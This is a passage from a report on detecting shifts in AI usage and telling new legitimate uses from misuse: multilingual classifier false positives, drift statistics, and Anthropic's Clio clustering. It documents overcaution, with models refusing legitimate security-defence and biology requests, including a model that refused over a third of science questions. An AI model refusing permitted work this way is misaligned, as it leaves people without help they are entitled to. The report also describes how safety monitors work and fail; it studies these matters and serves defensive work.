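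*HaloGuard*, a classifier from the company Astroware, shows the largest gap. Its developers trained it on 46 languages and tried to balance harmful and harmless examples in each, so that it would not treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the share of harmless prompts that the smaller of its two versions wrongly flagged:

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged |
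|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 16.2% |
| English | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% |

The larger version did somewhat better, but it still flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts in the Indic group and 52.6% in the Southeast Asian group.

The table shows a serious failure but does not establish its cause. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which had a far lower error rate. These figures do not support the developers' explanation, which blames thin training data and says that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples. The developers also say that these two groups lost the most harmful examples in translation, because the translating models refused to handle them.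 That loss could still matter, and so could how much text in each language the underlying model had been trained on beforehand.

Tests on the guards that check AI agents found smaller effects. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 agent actions that earlier researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. They translated only the user's instruction, so any change in a guard's verdict had to come from the language. Among the nine smallest guards, the share of verdicts that changed, beyond the guards' normal noise, rose from 1.5% in French to 4.4% in Amharic. Mid-sized guards tended to block more harmless actions after translation. The worst of them, Nemotron 3.5, blocked an extra 5.0 percentage points in Amharic and 4.7 in German, a widely spoken language. The verdicts of guards built on leading commercial models barely changed.

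The average can hide much larger effects on individual users. Translating a single instruction from English into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that one guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Someone who gave that instruction in Turkish would have found the agent almost unusable.

The same unevenness appears when the model itself decides what to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three open models on harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. Llama refused 25.0% of those in Amharic and 4.8% of those in Dutch, which fits the idea that rare languages fare worse. But Olmo refused 47.9% in Czech and only 6.5% in Amharic, which doesn't fit that idea. After extra safety training in many languages, Llama's refusals in Amharic fell to zero, so at least some of these gaps can be fixed.

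Sometimes the main problem is that the model misunderstands the request. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts overall, but English and the African languages differed more clearly in how often answers missed the point. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) likewise found more uncertain responses in languages with little training data, but 22 of its 61 model configurations were easier to misuse in English.

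Small test sets can make these differences look larger than they are. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a detector has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and researchers test 100 cases in each, chance alone produces an expected gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. In their own tests, differences in false-positive rates between languages were no larger than chance would explain for any of the three newest systems, once romanised Hindi was excluded for the smallest system. *SITO* found a false-positive rate of 4.3% on original Ukrainian text and 1.3% on English, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The errors all came from a small set of harmless texts that differed only slightly from harmful ones.

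A detector can also have a low false-positive rate because it cannot process the language at all. The simplest system that Sabadin and colleagues tested, a list of offensive words, flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, but it also missed every hateful one because its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script and the test sentences were in Latin letters.

### Professions that sound like misuse

A security tester, who attacks a company's systems with its permission, asks many of the same questions as an intruder. A virologist who studies how bird flu adapts to mammals needs facts that could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. AI safety researchers write prompts meant to break a model's safeguards, or train small models to deceive, so they can study how to prevent both.

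Suppose the word "payload", which in hacking means the harmful part of an attack, appears in 60% of misusers' requests, 60% of security testers' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. If a classifier's developers leave security testers out of the reference set, the word looks 600 times as common in misuse as in legitimate use, and the classifier learns to treat it as strong evidence of misuse. But the word doesn't help distinguish misusers from security testers, who use it just as often.

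*Exstill* (2026) tested several guard models on harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Three public models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the prompts, while the paper's own guard flagged 9.8%. The error rate on ordinary requests should be much lower, because the test included only difficult cases. But the test rates may apply to professionals whose ordinary requests sound harmful.

The best evidence from real work comes from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 2,390 legitimate requests from the defenders. The models refused or gave only vague help with 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. By task, it reached 43.8% for hardening a system against attack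 and 34.3% for analysing malware. The models all date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Whether a request contained attack terms or a claim of permission predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the request's overall meaning did much better. The models were apparently responding to how closely a request resembled harmful material in general, so removing a few words from a list would not have fixed the problem.

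Explaining the purpose of a request made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or having permission, compared with 11.6% of requests that did not. Removing the explanation from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect in small models used for criminal law, where stating a legal authority also increased refusals. A sentence in a prompt is easy to fake, which is one reason providers have turned to verified access.

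Biologists have had similar trouble with Claude Fable 5, which passes flagged requests to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research because its safeguards covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a standard test of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when the less capable model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. So the safeguards must have stopped Fable 5 from answering more than a third of the questions.

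AI researchers complained about the same model when it came out in June. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, wrote that its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). In a discussion under Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, one researcher reported being flagged for asking why few people had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Neither remark shows how often the model flagged legitimate requests, but an Anthropic spokesperson told The Register that the company had made its safeguards too stringent (*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

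Real expertise does not prove that a request is safe, either. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked accounts whose users had evaded its regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their biological research. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that the people in the case studies were "working scientists". Their projects included work on bird flu's adaptation to mammals and a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity and said it could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm.

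## Detecting that usage has shifted

To find out whether overall usage has changed, analysts compare a recent sample with an older one, often the reference set used to build the baseline. If 5% of accounts now run agents all night and only 1% did in the spring, the baseline is out of date, even if the provider disapproves of the new use.

Analysts first reduce each session to features they can compare. Session length and the number of tool calls are already numbers, and language is a category. For the text itself, they can use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The choice of features limits which changes a test can detect, so analysts who compare only session lengths will not learn that many users have switched from English to Hindi.

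### The population stability index

One of the simplest measures comes from banking. A bank may have to wait a year to learn which borrowers default, so in the meantime it checks whether its current applicants still resemble the people whose records it used to build its credit-scoring model. The usual check is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard. The analyst sorts a feature into bins and compares p, the share of the old sample in each bin, with q, the share of the new sample:

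PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

The sum runs over all the bins. It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a common rule of thumb: a value below 0.1 means a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and above 0.2 a significant one.

Suppose a provider sorts sessions into three lengths and compares spring with autumn:

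| Session length | Old share (p) | New share (q) | (q − p) · ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| Medium | 9% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Long | 1% | 5% | 0.064 |
| Total | | | 0.068 |

Long sessions have become five times as common, but the index is only about 0.07, a "very slight" change. A detector that flags every long session would produce five times as many flags for the same amount of traffic. Long sessions account for 94% of the index, but a class that starts at 1% has to grow more than sixfold before the index reaches 0.1.

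The customary levels also ignore sample size. With ten equally full bins and 100 sessions in each sample, chance alone produces an average index of nearly 0.2 when nothing has changed. At a large provider, a conventional significance test would instead flag changes too small to matter. With a million sessions in each sample, a rise in long sessions from 1.00% to 1.04% would be significant at the 1% level, but too small to justify rebuilding a baseline. Du Pisanie and colleagues recognise both problems and suggest measures of the size of a change, including the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap is easy to understand, but in the earlier example it is 95%, which also hides the growth in long sessions.

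### Tails and subgroups

Rare sessions need a separate test. If 1% of sessions used to be long, a new sample of 200 should contain about two long ones. If that rate hadn't changed, only about one sample in 25,000 would contain ten or more, so chance is a poor explanation for finding ten. Counting long sessions detects this change, which the stability index rates as negligible. The same test would have suited Claude Code usage in the winter of 2025–26, when the longest turns grew much longer while the median barely moved.

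An overall comparison can also miss a change within a small group of users. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) tested common drift detectors on artificial data in which only one subgroup changed. The detectors found the change only when the subgroup made up a large fraction of the data. A provider could therefore miss a complete change in how Amharic speakers use its model if they are a small share of its users.

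One remedy is to monitor each subgroup separately. DriftInspector, the method in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024), compares a model's performance between an old and a new window, both in each subgroup and across the whole population, and allows for the greater random variation in small groups. But more tests mean more false alarms. A provider that tests 100 languages every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect five false alarms a week. Requiring stronger evidence from each test would reduce these, but the provider would then take longer to notice real changes in the least-used languages.

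### Shuffled samples and classifiers

A permutation test shows how large a difference chance would produce. Suppose an analyst has 5,000 old and 5,000 new sessions, and their average lengths differ by two minutes. The analyst randomly splits all 10,000 sessions into two groups of 5,000, measures the difference again, and repeats this 999 times. If 4 of the 999 splits produce a difference of at least two minutes, the p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.5%. The same procedure works with almost any measure of difference, including the stability index.

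The shuffle is fair only if the sessions are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Sessions from one account usually resemble each other, so a single heavy user who joins in autumn can make the whole population seem to have changed. Analysts can avoid this by shuffling whole accounts instead of sessions.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old sessions from new ones. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) explains that if nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance on sessions it has not seen. On 1,000 unseen sessions, half old and half new, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% would be strong evidence of a shift.

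The classifier can use many features at once, including embeddings, so it can find combinations that separate tests would miss. For instance, long sessions and Korean sessions might each be as common as before, while long sessions in Korean are new. The sessions it most confidently labels as new are also a good place to start reading. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shifts, found such examples useful for working out what had changed.

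But the classifier will use any feature that helps it distinguish the two periods. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, warns against features that simply increase with time, because they separate any two periods. A classifier given the date or the app's version number could distinguish September from October perfectly even if users behaved exactly as before.

### Checking every day

Daily testing can help a provider detect a shift sooner, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

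Statisticians have solved this problem by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that new sessions differ from old ones, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. No strategy makes money on average in a fair game, so large winnings are evidence that usage has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to language models, using a test that raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 1/α units, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the alarm goes off at 20 units. If usage hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so analysts can check the total after every session without increasing the risk of a false alarm beyond that limit.

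Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, show how to set the odds when all the provider has is a fixed sample of n old observations. Applied to session lengths, their method ranks each new session among the old ones, which leaves n + 1 possible positions. If nothing has changed, the probability that new session number t lands in position j is

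(1 + earlier new sessions in position j) ÷ (n + t)

When 99 old sessions are ranked by length, a new session can fall in any of 100 positions, each with a starting probability of 1%. If three of the first ten new sessions are longer than every old one, the probability that the next one will also be longer than every old one rises to 4/110, or 3.6%. This adjustment allows for the possibility that the old sample contained too few long sessions by chance.

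The method then gives the rank a score and subtracts the score expected under those probabilities. The result is Z, and the gambler's wealth M changes as follows:

new M = old M × (1 + λZ)

The method sets λ, the size and direction of the bet, using only earlier sessions. One scoring rule is the session's percentile minus one half. Near the start, when the expected score is close to zero, a session at the 90th percentile has a Z of about 0.4. With λ at 0.5, that session multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2, while a session at the 30th percentile multiplies it by 0.9. If sessions are getting longer, the gains outweigh the losses.

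That scoring rule fails if very short and very long sessions become more common together, because the scores cancel out. In simulations of such symmetric changes, with 1,000 old observations, it almost never detected the change within 1,000 new ones. A rule that scored distance from the middle detected it almost every time. Kuang and Xia recommend running both rules and averaging the two gamblers' wealth. The average preserves the 5% limit and is always at least half the better gambler's wealth.

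Their old sample stays fixed to keep the evidence of a change from fading. Many detectors instead add each new observation to the sample they compare against. After a change, sessions of the new kind enter that sample and make later ones seem less unusual, even as the new use spreads.

A fixed sample of old conversations also limits how small a shift the provider can detect. Suppose the provider has fifty old conversations in Amharic, and some feature of them follows a bell curve. If the average then moves by a fifth of a standard deviation, Kuang and Xia's formula implies that no test that keeps false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution can have more than a 41% chance of ever detecting the change. Millions of new conversations would not raise that ceiling, because the provider would still know too little about the old ones. The guarantee also assumes that observations are independent,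 but sessions from the same user are not.

### How far real prompts shift

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) contains the most detailed public measurements. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million queries from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. The study covers April 2023 to May 2024, before coding agents became common. It groups users by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. It then compares prompts between earlier and later months, between user groups and between nine regions, in 192 combinations.

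To measure the effect on performance, Seegmiller and Preum trained three base models on each of 27 datasets, producing 81 models. They compared each one with a model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test, using GPT-4o to judge which model's answers were better. They measured similarity with MAUVE, an embedding-based score where 1 means two sets of text are nearly alike.

| What differed between training and test | Similarity of prompts | Rival won | Rival lost |
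|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |

The rest were ties. Prompts clearly changed over the year, and both the difference and the loss in performance tended to grow as more months passed between training and test. In a small sample that the researchers read, later prompts were longer and had more explicit formatting instructions.

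The size of a shift did not predict its effect well, though. User groups differed slightly less than time periods on MAUVE, yet the rival won twice as often in the user-group tests. Part of that gap comes from how the tests were designed. In the tests over time, the rival trained on all the months up to the test, including those its opponent had trained on. In the other tests, the two models' training data came from different groups or regions. The 88% and 44% therefore can't be compared directly to judge how much region and time matter.

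The regional figure of 0.05 also needs caution. The study was meant to include only English prompts, but its printed example from Paris is in French, so some of the regional difference may come from differences in language that the filter missed. The study tested how well models answer, not how well classifiers detect misuse. It gives providers good reason to check a classifier on new user groups, but it doesn't estimate how many more mistakes the classifier would make on them.

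### Finding out what changed

An alarm is more useful if it comes with examples of what changed. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a system that detects a change in normal network traffic, selects samples that explain it and then updates itself. The system estimates the probability that each connection is normal. It sorts these probabilities into two histograms, one for old traffic and one for new, and runs a permutation test on the difference.

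If the histograms differ, the system searches for a small set of old and new connections that together reproduce the new distribution. It penalises each extra connection, so it keeps only those that help. For AI usage, such a set might consist of a few hundred overnight agent sessions and some older chats that represent unchanged usage. The set would show a reviewer which sessions account for the shift, but not why people started them.

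The system then trains on the selected examples, while a frozen copy of the old model keeps it from forgetting what it learned earlier. On F1, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, it beat earlier adaptive systems by up to 11.72%. In one test, the system was trained on Kyoto University traffic from 2007, updated on traffic from 2011 and tested on traffic through 2014. Another test moved from a 2017 dataset to a 2019 dataset that contained very little normal traffic. To balance the 2019 dataset, the researchers generated 98% of its normal examples artificially, so the test is weak evidence that the system can adapt to real changes in normal traffic. The system also labels new traffic without human review, so it could learn to accept an attack it had mislabeled as normal.

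For text, a language model can describe the change in words. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the gambler revise its guess about what has changed as data arrive. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions that might separate old texts from new. They tested this version on restaurant reviews in which they had raised the share mentioning ambience from 52% to 88%. It soon settled on the question of whether a review mentioned ambience, and it detected the change faster than monitors that used only embeddings. A fixed monitor that already had a description of the right topic was also slower, apparently because the description translated poorly into an embedding.

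The same team then studied an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. They compared drafts and doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after a known model update. This time embeddings detected the change faster, because the update had altered the notes in many ways. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful. The questions showed that doctors were restructuring notes and removing unnecessary text less often, which matched what many of the rheumatologists reported. Zhou and colleagues caution that a language model may name something that merely accompanies the real cause.

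### Weekends and tax deadlines

Some shifts in usage are temporary. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax-related requests to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May, according to Anthropic. They stayed about as high on 15 April and fell sharply on the 16th. A provider that rebuilt its baseline from that week's traffic would treat the high volume of tax requests as normal, then mistake the return to usual levels for a new shift.

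Usage also follows a smaller weekly cycle. The personal share of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If the weekend figure is 49%, the stability index between a Wednesday and a Saturday is about 0.08. An ordinary weekend moves the index more than the fivefold growth in long sessions did in the earlier example. In Claude Code, work on AI agents, automated trading and games also takes a larger share at weekends.

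*Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) defines a recurring drift as one in which an earlier distribution returns after an absence. A system that handles it has to remember old patterns as well as learn new ones. Analysts can easily check for weekly cycles by comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays, but annual cycles require data from previous years, and a provider may have little or no such data for a new product. Claude Code, for example, had existed for only one earlier tax season.

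Analysts can also compare a new period with every stored period instead of only the latest. Oda did this on a benchmark of insect data with five known change points and found that three separate stretches closely matched. The matches reflected a temperature cycle, which the method recovered without prior information about it. A provider could similarly recognise the start of a school term from the previous year's data.

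Another option is to let the baseline change over time. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) list seasonal trends among the reasons detectors misclassify harmless behaviour. Their system estimates what is normal at each point in time and rescales the data to match. During training, it learns to separate normal activity from artificial anomalies. The researchers acknowledge that its estimates can be less accurate if real anomalies differ from the artificial ones.

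A use can be both seasonal and growing. If tax requests rise twelvefold next April instead of eightfold, the April peak is recurring but the extra growth may last. The only sure way to find out is to wait, but a provider that waits a full year leaves the affected users with unnecessary flags in the meantime.

### Measuring harm with a few labels

So far, all the alarms have been about how people use AI. A provider also wants to know whether its detectors are making more mistakes, which requires labelled cases. Human reviewers can label only a few, while another AI model can label many but gets some wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In its simplest form, their estimate is

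error rate = AI-labelled rate on unreviewed cases + (human-labelled rate − AI-labelled rate on reviewed cases)

Suppose an AI labeller finds that a safety classifier is wrong in 6% of unreviewed cases. On the cases that people also reviewed, the AI labeller found an error rate of 5% and the people found 8%. The AI labeller's rate was 3 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 9%. The monitor raises an alarm only when the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the average error rate since monitoring began has exceeded the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance, so a harmless change in usage should not set it off.

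In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and harder ones began to arrive at step 200. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, and a method that used only human-style true labels raised one at around step 530. In an image task, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and the same two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, respectively. A method with no true labels never raised an alarm during the test.

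The improvement is modest, and the experiments used a lenient default limit of 25% on false alarms. A stricter limit would lengthen the delay. Better AI labellers shortened the delay. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450, compared with step 509 for the weakest labeller tested.

A long quiet period would also slow the monitor, because it averages over its whole history. In the language experiment, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit after the harder questions arrived. If the same jump in errors had come after 2,000 quiet steps instead of 200, the average would have taken about 800 steps to cross it. A provider could restart the average regularly, but each restart is another chance for a false alarm.

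The correction also depends on which cases people review. In the experiments, the true labels came from a random sample of current data. A provider's reviewers mostly see flagged cases and appeals. If the AI labeller makes different mistakes on those cases than on ordinary traffic, the 3-point correction in the example would be wrong.

### What input tests cannot detect

A clear shift in usage can be harmless. *Failing Loudly* includes a test with photographs of objects taken from different angles. The detectors correctly detected the difference between the old and new photographs, but the image classifier worked as well as before. Responding to every detected shift is wasteful. In one of Oda's experiments, where only the inputs changed, always retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

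The reverse case, pure concept drift with P(x) unchanged, is worse for a provider. Any test without labels calculates its result from x alone, so if the distribution of x stays the same, so does the distribution of results. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes this as a mathematical boundary rather than an engineering shortcoming. In its tests of pure concept drift, no label-free measure changed at all. In the earlier network-scan example, where the intruders' share grew but the requests read the same, the stability index is zero, and a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones does no better than chance.

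In practice, misuse often changes the inputs somewhat as well. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that label-free tests can detect these mixed drifts. But an alarm from such a test shows only that the inputs have changed, not what the new sessions are for.

A monitor that has labels can separate the two kinds of drift. Oda built one that measures how much the inputs changed and, separately, how much the relation between inputs and labels changed. On artificial data it classified every change correctly and raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. When the old and new inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that they are incomparable, because there are too few similar cases to show whether the labels have changed. This would often happen with an entirely new kind of agent work.

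The detector's speed depends on how quickly reviewers label cases. With immediate labels, it detected concept drift after about 1,300 observations. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 observations, detection took 2,300, and with a delay of 2,000 it took 3,300. The delays did not slow the detection of input drift. A provider whose reviewers need three weeks to decide a case will therefore learn of a new pattern of misuse at least three weeks late if the requests look the same as before.

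## Telling a new legitimate use from a new kind of misuse

Suppose a shift test shows that 600 accounts have started doing something new. They could be customers of a popular new tool, or they could all belong to one spammer. Either way, the accounts resemble each other, have little in common with the reference set and grow in number every week.

### Finding a new class in a stream

An ordinary classifier assigns every case to one of the classes it learned in training, even when the case is of a new kind. Masud, Gao and colleagues designed a program called ECSMiner (2011) to set such cases aside. It combines several classifiers, each trained on a different stretch of past data. Each classifier groups its data into clusters and stores the centre and radius of each one. The classifiers vote on a known class for a new case if it falls inside any of their clusters; otherwise, ECSMiner puts the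 case in a buffer.

ECSMiner then checks whether the buffered cases belong together. For each one, let a be its average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer, and b its average distance to the q nearest members of the closest known class:

score = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a case lies closer to other outliers than to anything familiar. If more than q buffered cases have positive scores under every classifier, ECSMiner declares a new class. With invented distances, three AI sessions might score as follows:

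| Session | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight run of a new coding agent | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| One person pasting in a whole novel | 9 | 6 | −0.33 |
| Request from a spammer's script | 0.5 | 8 | 0.94 |

The spam scores highest because a single script wrote all of it. ECSMiner would correctly label both the coding agent and the spam as new classes. A tight group is evidence that a use is new, but it doesn't show whether the use is legitimate. Masud and colleagues tested ECSMiner on records of forest cover and network traffic, among other data. They used the same formula for both, although a new class was a type of tree in the forest data and usually a type of attack in the network data.

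MINAS, a later program by de Faria, de Carvalho and Gama (2016), needs no labels once it is running. It clusters the buffered cases, discards clusters that are too small or too loose, and measures how far the rest are from the known ones. It treats a nearby cluster as an extension of a known class and a distant one as a novelty. It might sensibly treat overnight coding as an extension of daytime coding. But distance is a poor guide to whether a use is permitted, because a request to scan one's own network and a request to scan a stranger's can be worded almost identically.

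Both programs work on rows of numbers. Later researchers kept the idea but changed how the data is represented. In generalised category discovery, which Vaze, Han and colleagues proposed in 2022, a neural network learns from partly labelled images and sorts the unlabelled ones into both known and new categories. For conversations, a language model can first write down what the user wanted, so that the grouping depends on the task rather than the exact words.

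### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, Anthropic's clustering tool from 2024, uses a model to read each conversation and answer questions about it, such as what task the user asked for, leaving out private details. Clio turns the answers into embeddings and groups them with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. A model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary. Clio arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy and displays them on a map, which analysts can colour by size, growth rate or the share of conversations that the safety classifiers flagged. In the paper's example, a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

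A fast-growing group of chats with an unfamiliar title is a good place to look for a new use. A reviewer can judge the group by its description and open individual chats only if something seems wrong.

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards groups with too few accounts and removes any description that contains private information. For safety work it switches these protections off, because even a small group may matter. Safety results can be traced to accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can see them. If a group looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read the conversations themselves. Clio therefore reduces how many private chats people read, but they still need to read some.

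To test Clio, Anthropic had a model write 19,476 artificial chats from a known list of topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy stayed high across languages. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject. The test doesn't show whether Clio can find a new use among real conversations, which don't come from a known list, or whether a reviewer can judge a group of conversations correctly from its summary alone.

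K-means also puts every conversation in some group, so the first twenty users of a new method can disappear into a large group with a vague title. ECSMiner's buffer avoids this problem. Anthropic says Clio may group rare topics badly and warns that it isn't useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse.

### What the classifiers got wrong

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Analysts compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, so the groups where they differed were the useful ones to examine.

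Groups with many flags but low concern were probably false positives. They included conversations about choosing a profile picture, as well as the CV advice, networking questions and Dungeons & Dragons statistics mentioned earlier.

None of these uses was new, and Dungeons & Dragons was fifty years old at the time. So a provider can't assume that a legitimate use will stop setting off flags once it becomes familiar, because someone still has to find and correct the error.

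The comparison also found likely misses, and not only in translations. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These rates are harder to interpret than the Dungeons & Dragons result. Anthropic treated the model's concern ratings as the truth, but a disagreement shows only that either the classifier or the rating was wrong. Some of the unflagged role-play may have been harmless.

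### Coordinated misuse and new features

Clio revealed the spam network mentioned earlier because many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. Another group of accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed those accounts because they were coordinated, and noted that it generally doesn't ban anyone for a single breach of its rule on explicit content. A third investigation began with unusually heavy traffic from several accounts, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

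In all three cases, investigators used the group as a lead and made the decision after examining the accounts. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, since they might include innocent users.

The launch of computer use in October 2024, which let Claude operate a computer desktop, is the closest published example of judging a use with no history. Anthropic ran Clio on conversations in which Claude was using this new ability. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and to act against some accounts, but the Clio paper doesn't report how many new uses they accepted or rejected.

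Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic did the same with conversations about politics. It found plenty of harmless civics questions and academic research. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which broke a rule that Anthropic narrowed in 2025. The groups showed accurately what people were doing, but whether it was misuse depended on that rule.

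Anthropic still appears to use this kind of analysis. *Safeguarding Claude*, a summary of the company's methods on the developer site C# Corner, lists "Claude Insights", a privacy-preserving analysis of traffic, as part of Anthropic's continuous monitoring. It also describes hierarchical summarisation, which condenses many interactions into summaries and then combines those summaries. This method is meant to detect harms such as influence operations, where each message may look ordinary and the problem is visible only when the messages are considered together.

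### Questions for judging a new group

Suppose the 600 accounts all run agents that visit company websites, collect the names of staff and write a personal message to each. They might belong to sales teams that have bought a new tool, or to criminals preparing phishing emails. Reviewers can learn a lot by asking what harm could result, who benefits, whether the accounts are coordinated and whether there is an ordinary explanation.

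The possible harm determines how sure reviewers need to be. Let C be the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate user and H the cost of letting a misuser continue. Blocking has the lower expected cost when the probability of misuse is above

C ÷ (C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If letting a misuser through is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%. Nobody knows precisely how bad each mistake is, but the formula explains why a provider might leave a suspected spam group running during an investigation but block a suspicious biology group immediately. Anthropic gave essentially this reason for launching Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false positives, but thought misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

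Reviewers can also ask who benefits from the activity, and whether it depends on deceiving someone. A phishing email works only if the recipient is mistaken about who sent it, while a salesperson wants the recipient to know which company is writing. Several rules in Anthropic's usage policy are based on the same distinction. They forbid hiding who sponsors political content or seeding search engines with sites that pose as independent, but they allow clearly disclosed parody. A new kind of advertising can be annoying without being deceptive, and reviewers shouldn't treat their own dislike of it as evidence of misuse.

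Coordination is harder to interpret. The policy prohibits coordinating malicious activity across accounts and opening several accounts to avoid detection. Identical prompts from 600 accounts opened on the same afternoon with the same few payment cards would be strong evidence of common control. But identical prompts alone are weak evidence, because a popular tool sends the same hidden instructions for all its customers and a teacher may set the same exercise for a whole class. Coordination can also be legitimate, as it is among the 600 employees of a company. Reviewers therefore need to look for signs of evasion, such as work that moves to a new account whenever the provider blocks the old one.

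An ordinary explanation is most useful when reviewers can check its predictions. If a new sales tool is responsible for the activity, the activity should have begun after the tool's release, should probably drop at weekends, and should come from accounts belonging to many unrelated companies. Failed predictions make the explanation less likely, but successful ones don't rule out misuse, because a determined misuser could have copied the pattern. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research.

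The answer may also differ among members of the group. If reviewers pick 40 of the 600 accounts at random and find no misuse, they can be fairly confident that most of the group is legitimate. But about 40 of the 600 accounts (7%) could still be misusers, since a sample of this size would miss that many about one time in twenty. Accepting the sales tool as normal should therefore not exempt everyone who uses it from phishing checks.

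### When the request looks the same either way

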